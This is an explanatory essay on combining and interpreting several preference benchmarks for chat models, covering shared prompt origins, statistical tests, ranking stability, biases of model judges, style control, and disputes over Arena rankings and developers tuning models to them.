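Testing many versions of a model on several suites gets expensive. In 2024, Li and colleagues put the price of judging one model at $20 for Arena-Hard and $10 each for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so testing 20 versions on all three would have cost $800. Generating the responses can cost far more than judging them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its smaller reasoning model.

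Combining more suites does not always give a better answer, and an average of accuracy tests is no substitute for a preference test. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, ranked thousands of open models by their combined accuracy on five benchmarks. They compared this ranking with one from a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation was only 0.15. The best-matching of the benchmarks' 52 tasks reached 0.49 on its own. Giving each question its own weight raised the correlation to 0.71, but learning the weights required about 1,000 models whose preference ranking was already known. The preferences were also simulated, and with a different reward model the weighted questions reached only 0.33.

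Suites with unrelated prompts can also give redundant results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks for agents. A single factor explained 67% of the variance in scores, so a system that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on most. Part of this factor is probably general ability, which matters less in a comparison of similar models. A team choosing between two such models may therefore learn more from an extra suite than it would expect from the 67% figure.

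### Suites with a common origin

Many suites with different names share prompts, sources or developers:

| Origin | Suites that draw on it |
|---|---|
| Arena | Arena-Hard takes all its prompts from Arena's visitors |
| Vicuna questions | AlpacaEval includes 80 of them, and MT-Bench, by the same developers as Vicuna, repeats at least one |
| AlpacaFarm's five sources | AlpacaEval and HELM Instruct |
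| WildChat | WildBench and IFBench |
| IFEval | Multi-IF and M-IFEval |
| IFBench and AdvancedIF | ComplexIF |

If two of three suites have the same origin, a plain average gives that origin two thirds of the weight. One remedy is to average the related suites first and then combine the result with the remaining suite.

A small overlap distorts results less. The Vicuna questions make up a tenth of AlpacaEval, so even if a model's win rate on them were 20 points higher than on the other prompts, its overall win rate would rise by only 2 points.

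The link between Arena-Hard and Arena matters more, because Li and colleagues made Arena-Hard from Arena's prompts and validated it against Arena's ranking. If a model does well on both, that is good evidence that the model judge imitates Arena's voters. It is weaker evidence that other people would prefer the tested model, because both sets of prompts come from the same unusual group of visitors.

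An analyst can trace links between suites by checking where each suite's prompts came from and then searching for near-duplicates across suites. The search alone can miss links, because two samples from WildChat may have no prompts in common and still reflect the same users and years.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Papers on chatbots have often reported these three suites together. They complement each other to some extent, since MT-Bench has follow-up questions, AlpacaEval has short everyday requests, and Arena-Hard has difficult technical ones.

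The combined mix of prompts is still far from what the public asks. If the three suites are averaged equally, coding gets about a quarter of the weight, mainly because of Arena-Hard, whereas it accounts for 4% of messages from ChatGPT's personal users. Pooling all the prompts gives coding about the same weight but reduces MT-Bench's share from a third to 6%.

The published scores also use different scales. MT-Bench usually reports an average rating from 1 to 10, whereas AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report win rates against different reference models, so an average of the three numbers has no clear meaning. Anyone comparing two models should instead run both on all three prompt sets and have one judge compare their responses directly under one scoring rule.

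MT-Bench is hardly worth including when comparing two strong models. It costs half as much as Arena-Hard but separates far fewer pairs of models. AlpacaEval separates more pairs than MT-Bench, but its scores can be noisy. In *Olmo 3*, they had a standard deviation of 1.2 points when the team repeated the same test, about six times that of the knowledge exam MMLU.

An appendix to *Olmo 3* explains why developers keep using such suites. The team dislikes the style of responses that score well on them, but wants the attention that high scores bring and sees few alternatives for testing general chat. These are good reasons for a small laboratory to report AlpacaEval, but they don't give a buyer reason to rely on it.

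None of the three suites contains long conversations or the many-step jobs that people now give to agents, and their prompts have been public since 2024 or earlier. For a claim about English-speaking chatbot users in general, a better combination would be AlpacaEval's short requests, WildBench's longer ones and PRISM's unguided conversations. These have largely separate origins. Adding a private sample of recent requests would make up for the age of the public prompts.

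### Suites held back until development ends

A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will partly select for luck. If 20 versions are equally good and each win rate has an independent error of 2.2 points, as on 500 prompts, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average. The effect is smaller when all versions answer the same prompts, because some of the errors are shared. Repeated testing on one suite also favours training choices that suit that suite.

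To measure this, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, divided their tests into a development group and an unseen group. They used the development group to choose training data and methods, and did not look at scores on the unseen group until the models were finished. For most skills, they had at least one suite in each group:

| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
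| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Checkable instructions | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
| Open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |

Most of the team's decisions held up on the unseen suites, but the decision to add persona data, a collection of machine-written examples, clearly did not. The data raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 53.6% to 72.8%. On IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 constraint types that are not in IFEval, the model scored 17.6% with the data and 18.0% without it. A team using only IFEval would have concluded that the data taught the model to follow instructions in general.

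MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The trained models kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't requested, and this interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted their answers.

HREF is the closest of the unseen suites to an ordinary preference test. Professional writers supplied its prompts, which cover 11 tasks such as brainstorming, rewriting and summarising. It reversed the order of Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 at both sizes:

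| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2% | 38.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4% | 45.6% |

Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two suites contain different kinds of instruction. That may be part of the reason, but the judges differ too. For most tasks, HREF's judge was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which was also one of the models tested, and HREF's reference responses came from a larger Llama. The scores alone therefore do not show how much the prompts contributed.

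Later projects also separated development suites from held-out ones. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team did not run its held-out tests before release, and the gains from development largely carried over to those tests. *OPEN-1B* (2026) also reports development and held-out results separately. *Olmo 3* held back one suite for long texts and four for safety. The safety suites fill a gap in Tülu 3, which had used all of its safety suites for development.

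A held-back suite does not stay unseen for long. GPQA and the exam-question collection AGIEval were unseen tests for Tülu 3, but the Olmo 3 team used both to choose training data. Once a team has used a suite's results to guide development, it needs a new unseen suite for its next model.

If one team holds a suite back from training but other developers have trained on it, comparing their models on that suite is unfair to the first team. A company can avoid this by holding back a private sample of its own users' requests for evaluation, as long as it does not send those requests to a developer that may train on them.

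### Pooling, averaging and leaving one suite out

In this invented example, one judge compares models A and B directly on four suites, with no ties:

| Suite | Prompts | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 800 | 52% | 49–55% |
| Creative writing | 500 | 61% | 57–65% |
| Requests from a chat service | 1,000 | 54% | 51–57% |
| Programming | 600 | 47% | 43–51% |

The simplest method is to pool all the prompts. A then wins 1,543 of 2,900 comparisons, or 53.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That is a clear lead on this collection of prompts. However, the chat service suite counts twice as much as the creative writing suite only because it has twice as many prompts. If its developers had published 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000, those prompts would have dominated the result.

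Averaging the four win rates gives each suite the same weight:

(52 + 61 + 54 + 47) / 4 = 53.5%

Treating the suites as fixed gives a standard error of about 1 point, so A still leads clearly. The equal weights are also a choice. If the company knows what its users ask for, it should weight the suites to match, much as it would reweight categories within one prompt set. If the other three suites are weighted equally, B leads when programming counts for more than about 65% of the total.

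A different calculation treats the suites themselves as the sample. The four win rates have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is 5.8 / √4 = 2.9 points. With only four values, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 44% to 63%. If the four suites were a random sample of all suites of this kind, this interval would describe the average win rate over all of them.

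Someone chose these suites because they were well known, affordable or different from each other, so they are not a random sample of all suites. The interval tends to be too wide when the suites are deliberately varied and too narrow when they are related. The range from 44% to 63% therefore has no known error rate, but it suggests that a fifth suite could easily favour B.

The differences in A's win rate between the suites are very unlikely to be due to chance. If A had the same true win rate on all four, differences this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

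Leaving out one suite at a time shows how far the average depends on each:

| Suite left out | Average of the other three |
|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 54.0% |
| Creative writing | 51.0% |
| Requests from a chat service | 53.3% |
| Programming | 55.7% |

A stays ahead every time, but without creative writing it leads by only 2 points (51% to 49%), and the 95% interval for its win rate is about 49% to 53%. So most of A's overall lead comes from creative writing.

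*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use financial tools, applies the same check to its nine measures of quality. Omitting any one of them left the ranking of 13 models almost unchanged. The lowest Kendall's τ was 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models switched order. This was an easier test than leaving out a whole suite, because all nine measures describe the same tasks. When suites have related origins, an analyst should leave out the whole family, since removing only one member leaves much of the family's influence.

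### Averaging ranks

To compare many models, analysts often rank them on each suite and average the ranks. A similar measure, the mean win rate, is how often a model outscores the others across all the suites. Unlike the win rate in a preference test, it compares scores rather than responses. Both methods work even if the suites use different scales, such as MT-Bench ratings and AlpacaEval percentages.

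However, average ranks ignore the size of each lead. In the invented example, A ranks first on three suites and second on one, and its 52% on everyday questions counts as much as its 61% on creative writing. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both average ranks and average scores. This is useful because a disagreement between the two may mean that a few large leads are driving the average score.

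The mean win rate is also harder to manipulate than an average score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of 24 reasoning tasks a developer would have to train on to bring each of 4,507 models to the top of a leaderboard. The typical model needed 22 tasks if the leaderboard used the mean win rate, 13 if it used the average score, and 12 if it used the median score or compared each pair of models by which one did better on a majority of tasks.

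A very high score on a few tasks can raise a model's average, but under the mean win rate a model gets at most the credit for ranking first on each task. The majority rule also ignores the size of each lead, but it protects less against cheating because a model only has to beat each rival on more than half of the tasks. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task makes the model rank first on it, so the figures apply to very successful cheating. The protection is also limited when there are only four suites, because training on two affects half of the result.

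### On how many suites the result holds

Counting the suites where A has a statistically significant win is an unreliable way to tell how many suites A is really better on, though it is the usual one. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show why in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. If two models are equally good and each suite has a 5% chance of a false win for A, four independent suites have a 19% chance of at least one. In a simulation with 100 datasets and no real difference on any of them, simple counting gave at least one win in 96% of runs.

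They recommend a partial-conjunction test, which asks whether A is better on at least u of N suites. It starts from the p-value on each suite, the probability of a result at least this good for A if the two models were equally good. The p-values are then sorted from smallest to largest, and the test uses the one in position u:

p(at least u of N) = (N − u + 1) × p_(u)

The test for two suites multiplies the second-smallest p-value by three to account for false positives. If A were really better on only one of four suites, at least one of the two smallest p-values would come from the other three, and any of those three suites could have a small p-value by chance.

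In the invented example, the sorted p-values are below 0.001 for creative writing, 0.006 for the chat service, 0.13 for everyday questions and 0.93 for programming:

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on at least one suite | 4 × (less than 0.001) | Less than 0.001 |
| At least two | 3 × 0.0057 | 0.02 |
| At least three | 2 × 0.129 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1 × 0.93 | 0.93 |

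At the usual 5% level, the results support a win on at least two suites but not on three. A's 52% on everyday questions may be a real lead, but the suite would have needed about 2,400 prompts to establish it.

Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure for identifying which suites A wins. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Creative writing and the chat service pass (0.006 is below 0.017), but everyday questions fail (0.13 is above 0.025).

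The formula above is the Bonferroni version of the test, which remains valid when suites are related. Fisher's version is often better at detecting real differences but requires independent datasets. In a second simulation, with many correlated datasets, Fisher's version overcounted wins in 23% of runs and Bonferroni's in just under 5%. Bonferroni is the safer choice because many preference suites share prompts or sources.

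The correction can make a large difference. When Dror and colleagues compared two methods of classifying product reviews in 12 settings, simple counting gave one method ten wins, but the Bonferroni test supported only six. However, the test only accounts for chance. If the same judge is biased towards A on every suite, the p-values will be small even if A is no better.

### Whether diverse suites make rankings unstable

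Choosing suites with different prompts may make the combined ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that the more the tasks in a collection differ in how they rank models, the more easily trivial changes alter the overall ranking.

Their argument begins with Arrow's theorem, a result about elections from the 1950s. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a method turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking and has to meet four conditions:

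- no single task always decides the order;
- if every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two;
- the method works for every possible combination of rankings.

For three or more models, no method meets all four. The mean win rate breaks the condition about pairs, as Zhang and Hardt illustrate with three models and nine tasks:

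| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B each win 10 of their 18 contests, so they tie. After D joins, B has 19 wins out of 27 and A has 16, although no task has changed its mind about A and B. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but the order is the same.)

Zhang and Hardt studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate. For each, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of that group. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the group's ranking or more. Seven of the 11 benchmarks have only 26 models, so their top fifth is about five models and half the length is only two places.

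For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt used another kind of trivial change, replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They searched for the pattern of changes that altered the overall ranking most. Across benchmarks, the share of model pairs that changed places had a correlation of 0.96 with the amount of disagreement between tasks. That figure is inflated if it includes the two artificial benchmarks in the same plot, one with identical tasks and one with random scores.

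Changing the weights can change the models' overall order only if the tasks rank the models differently. In the four-suite example, B wins when programming has most of the weight because B won more often on the programming prompts. A programmer should want to know this, so dropping the programming suite to get a stable average would make the test worse.

Rankings also become less stable as the weights become more extreme. The Open LLM Leaderboard was one of the least stable benchmarks in the study, with 54% of model pairs changing places in the worst case. When every task kept at least half of its correct answers, so that no task could count more than twice as much as another, the figure fell to 13%. The analysis covered the leaderboard's top 100 models, many of which probably had similar scores.

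Arrow's theorem matters little when only two models are compared. If a judge compares A's and B's responses directly, neither the result on each suite nor the average depends on a third model. With three or more models, direct comparisons can form a cycle. In the nine-task example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Choosing a best model then requires deciding which tasks matter more.

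Real suites also don't produce every possible combination of rankings, since strong models tend to do well on most suites. Gordienko and colleagues cite earlier work on when a method can satisfy Arrow's other conditions if some combinations never occur. Combining measurements can also make a ranking steadier by averaging out noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested models on a summarising task with differently worded instructions. The average Kendall's τ between rankings from different wordings was 0.683 for the combined score and 0.615 for a single measure. This means that about 16% of model pairs changed order with the combined score, compared with 19% with the single measure. The improvement is small and comes from one dataset.

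Zhang and Hardt are right about large leaderboards that combine very different tasks into one rank. Their maintainers can measure the problem with *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation that calculates both diversity and sensitivity. (The tool of the same name by Perlitz and colleagues serves a different purpose.) Confidence intervals for such overall ranks are harder to find. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates them for one benchmark and leaves multiple benchmarks to future work.

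### Wording the finding

Each calculation in the four-suite example supports a different statement:

| Calculation | Result | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 53.2% (51.4–55.0%) | These 2,900 prompts, in these proportions |
| Average of the four suites | 53.5% (51.6–55.4%) | These four kinds of request, with equal weight |
| Average with suites as the sample | 53.5% (44–63%) | Other suites, if these were a random sample |
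| Average without creative writing | 51.0% (49–53%) | Whether the lead depends on that suite |
| Partial-conjunction test | At least two suites | How widely A's advantage holds |

"Users prefer A to B" goes beyond all of these results. "A won on three of four suites" is literally true, but it counts the 52% on everyday questions as a win although it could easily be chance. "A won 53% of 2,900 comparisons (p < 0.001)" is also true, and it hides the programming result. A fair summary would be:

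Model A did better than model B on two of four suites scored by the same judge, with win rates of 61% on creative writing (95% interval 57–65%) and 54% on requests from a chat service (51–57%). The intervals for everyday questions (52%, 49–55%) and programming (47%, 43–51%) include 50%, so those results do not establish which model is better. With equal weight for each suite, A's average win rate was 53.5%, but only 51.0% without creative writing.

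After the summary, the company should name the judge, give the source of each prompt set and explain why it chose these four suites. It should also list any other suites it ran but left out. Results on a held-back suite belong in a separate sentence, because only those results could not have influenced the model's development.

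## Finding errors that several suites share

Suites with different prompts can agree and still all be wrong. They may share a judge that favours model A, A may write in a style that judges and voters like whatever the content, or A's developer may have trained it on prompts like those in the tests. Averaging the suites' scores does not remove such an error, because it raises A's score on every suite.

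Adding suites can make the mistake more convincing. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge's bias gives A a win rate of 54%. The 95% interval from one suite of 500 prompts runs from just under 50% to 58%, so the result looks inconclusive. Pooling five such suites narrows the interval to between 52% and 56%, which looks like a clear win for A.

### Errors from a shared judge

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, to test whether benchmarks with the same stated concept, such as reasoning or refusing harmful requests, rank models alike. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they also tested whether a shared scoring method explains similar rankings better than a shared concept does. They divided the methods into scoring by a model judge and everything else, and ran a regression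 to predict how closely two benchmarks' rankings match. Sharing a method predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526), but sharing a concept did not (−0.058). When they divided the methods into three categories instead of two, both predicted similar rankings, but the method was still the stronger predictor (0.275 against 0.138).

These figures do not isolate the effect of the judge. Two benchmarks counted as sharing a method if both used a model judge, even a different one, or if neither did. If most of the refusal benchmarks used a model judge and most of the others did not, grouping by method would also largely separate safety from ability. One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers is a clearer example, because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with a model judge.

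A judge can also be good on one kind of comparison and poor on another. In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on three sets of labelled comparisons. MT-Bench's labels are expert preferences, JudgeBench's labels mark the correct response, and RewardBench consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. These are some of the agreement rates, leaving out ties:

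| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% | 88% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 83% | 87% | 92% |

The five judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that their ranks mean little. On JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, Llama and GPT-4o often chose the wrong answer. Ranked by kappa, Llama fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and chance cannot explain a fall in score from 84% to 66%. A team that uses technical prompts should therefore validate its judge on pairs with a right and a wrong answer, even if the judge did well on general chat.

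Published agreement rates also need careful interpretation. Gemini's agreement rate on MT-Bench is 85%, but its kappa is only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but part of this one may come from ties, which the 85% excludes and the kappa appears to include. If wins for each side and ties each made up a third of judgments, a kappa of 0.51 would mean about 67% raw agreement, so the different treatment of ties would account for about half of the gap.

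Swapping the order of the responses reveals position bias that running the judge twice would miss. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when run twice, yet the share of wins it gave the first position was 19 points from an even split. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare 15 models' responses with those of a reference model in both orders. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself only half the time, so GPT-4o must often have favoured a position. Using both orders cancels this bias on average, but more than half of the comparisons then contribute almost nothing to the ranking.

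Another sign of a judge effect is that models from the judge's own family do better with it than with other judges. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's responses in 30% of comparisons, that model would choose them in 51%. Some self-preference may be justified, since a strong judge may also write the better response. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using tasks with checkable answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) separates self-bias from quality statistically.

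The wording of the judge's instructions can change the result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of the same instructions. When the judges rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10, the kappa between versions averaged only 0.28. Repeated runs with identical wording averaged 0.89 across the study's tasks. This kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 as a full disagreement, so 0.28 probably understates how consistent the ratings were. But in some settings, changing the wording reversed the order of the tested models.

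### Crossing prompt sets with judges

The effect of the prompts can be separated from that of the judge only if every judge evaluates the responses to every prompt set. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to study the judges themselves, combining 25 open models with 15 judging procedures on four sets of human-labelled comparisons. The models' ranking as judges was much the same whichever procedure they used, but less consistent across the four sets.

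They also tested the judging instructions of popular suites. With GPT-4o as the judge, AlpacaEval's instructions gave 83.7% accuracy on MT-Bench's comparisons, against 79.8% for a simple request to name the better response. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the simple request did better, with 84.5% accuracy against 70.2% for AlpacaEval's instructions. A researcher who used only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which instructions are better.

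The same approach works for comparing two models. In this invented example, three judges with identical instructions compare A and B on three prompt sets. The figures are A's win rates:

| Prompt set | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 58% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Writing | 63% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| Programming | 53% | 47% | 41% | 47% |
| Average | 58% | 49% | 49% | 52% |

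A team that used only Judge 1 would report that A won on all three sets. The other judges put A slightly behind on average, so the agreement between the sets came largely from Judge 1.

Each cell is the sum of four parts:

W = m + s + j + e

Here m is the overall average, s is the prompt set's average minus m, j is the judge's average minus m, and e is the remainder. For programming with Judge 3, that is 41 = 52 − 5 − 3 − 3. The last −3 means that Judge 3 is harder on A's code than we would expect from its general severity and the difficulty of the programming set for A. A large remainder like this is a reason to read some of the responses, because the judge may have spotted errors that the other judges missed.

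Published results usually fill only one cell in each row, because every suite comes with its own judge. If the everyday set used Judge 1, the writing set Judge 2 and the programming set Judge 3, A's win rates would be 58%, 52% and 41%. From those three figures alone, we couldn't calculate how much of the 17-point range came from the prompts. In the full table, the prompt sets' averages across judges differ by up to 10 points.

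The full table requires fewer model responses than nine separate tests, because each model answers each prompt only once. All the judges see the same responses, so comparisons between them are fairly precise. With 500 prompts in each set and two judges who disagree on a quarter of them, the difference between the judges' averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Judge 1's 9-point difference from the others is therefore far too large to be due to chance.

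The table does not show which judge is right. Judge 1 may belong to the same model family as A, or it may be the only one that detects B's mistakes. To find out, the team can ask people to judge a random sample of the pairs the judges disagree on. The sample should also include some pairs they all agree on, because the judges may share a bias.

For a ranking of many models, the team can compare the rank correlation between different judges on the same prompts with the rank correlation between different prompt sets scored by the same judge. If the second is clearly higher, the ranking depends more on the judge than on the prompts. This comparison draws on a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959, which measures every trait with every method. Desai and colleagues could only approximate this method because the developers of existing benchmarks did not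 vary concepts and scoring methods systematically.

The judges also need to be independent of each other and of the rankings they check. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, a program trained on its votes that scores new models before enough people have voted. According to Arena's *AutoEval Scores*, it predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5, and its ranking has a correlation of more than 0.98 with the later ranking from live votes. AutoEval is therefore useful for predicting a model's place on Arena, but its agreement with Arena is no evidence that the voters are right, because it was trained to reproduce their votes.

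### Correcting for length and style

If the winning model's responses are much longer or more heavily formatted than the losing model's on every suite, the suites likely share a bias toward style. Changing the judge may not help, because both human and model judges can have this bias.

Dubois and colleagues showed how much length matters on AlpacaEval by telling GPT-4 Turbo to write shorter or longer answers. Against its own ordinary answers, its win rate was 23% when it was concise and 64% when it was wordy. They then built the length-controlled version of the suite, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long:

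P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × L + c × d)))

Here a is the model's general advantage over the reference model, and L is the difference in length, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The coefficient b measures how strongly length affects the judge. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, d, which may matter more for some models than for others. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, they set L to zero on every prompt and average the predicted probabilities.

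Suppose the difficulty term is zero, a is 0.1, and the model's longer answers add 0.3. Then the original win rate is about 60%, and the length-controlled one is 52.5%. In the test with GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 23–64% to 42–52%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The judge had probably rewarded length more than Arena's voters did, but the higher correlation does not show that the voters themselves have no preference for longer answers.

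Arena has a similar correction for its own votes. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the Bradley-Terry model gets extra terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term is

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

so a 20-token difference counts for 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

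Arena's *Sentiment Control* also controls for emoji and tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. Controlling for tone as well as format lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's.

The best correction for style can differ between kinds of request. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the search board went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style seemed to work differently there. Readers who compare scores across Arena's boards should check whether both include style control.

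These regressions can also remove real quality. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the regression cannot separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the explanation. An analyst should report the win rate with and without the correction. If the two win rates favour different models, a third model can rewrite a sample of both models' responses in the same format and at similar length. The same judge then compares the two models on the original responses and again on the rewritten ones. If people have checked that the rewriting did not change the content, a lead that disappears after rewriting probably came from style.

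Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following, and that the judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. If so, several preference suites could all reward a training change that makes a model's answers more pleasant to read without making them more accurate.

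Newer judges are better at recognising correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reach 96% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. They used a single set of judging instructions and did not measure the effect of formatting, so the judges may still favour certain styles. Suites that still use GPT-4-era judges do not benefit from this improvement.

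Human votes have a similar weakness. In July 2026 Arena used search agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and found 87% of them true. Models' factual accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation with their vote scores. As accuracy received more weight in the ranking, GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. The agents can make mistakes, and a model that makes no claims gets no penalty. Still, a high place in a preference ranking is weak evidence that a model makes few false claims, even when the ranking corrects for style.

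### The Llama 4 version tuned for Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that users of the public release noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the responses on Arena.

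LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the public version then ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

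The experimental version also ranked lower when Arena controlled for style and tone, so style explains part of its success. Reweighting the prompts could not have revealed that the score belonged to a different model. Before trusting a published result, a buyer should check that the model's exact name and version match those of the model on sale, and ideally rerun at least one suite on the version it would use.

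### Training on data from the test's source

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Arena's rules helped large developers tune their models to the site. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, so both sides of the dispute had an interest in the outcome.

Its training experiment shows how much data from Arena can help. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same number of examples but different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard:

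| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains are highly specific to Arena. The table does not fully support this, because training on any good set of conversations might improve chat responses without adding the knowledge that MMLU tests. A preference test on prompts from elsewhere, such as WildBench or PRISM, would have shown whether people who don't use Arena would notice the improvement.

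The experiment gives another reason why Arena and Arena-Hard are a poor check on each other, since training on Arena data may raise a model's score on both. A developer can also raise a model's Arena score by training on recent Arena prompts, because many visitors ask the same things. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

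Access to this data was uneven. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all test prompts, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers that tested more models received more prompts, and Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

Private testing also lets a developer publish the highest of several scores, even if it was highest by chance. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

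### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of these criticisms. It points out that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model judge, not Arena's voters. This is a fair objection to claims about how much a model would gain on Arena itself, but the experiment still matters to anyone who uses Arena-Hard to confirm an Arena result.

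LMArena replied that the 17-point difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. With errors of this size, the higher of two identical copies' scores would be about 6 points too high on average. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model was probably partly real, and choosing the better version is a legitimate use of testing.

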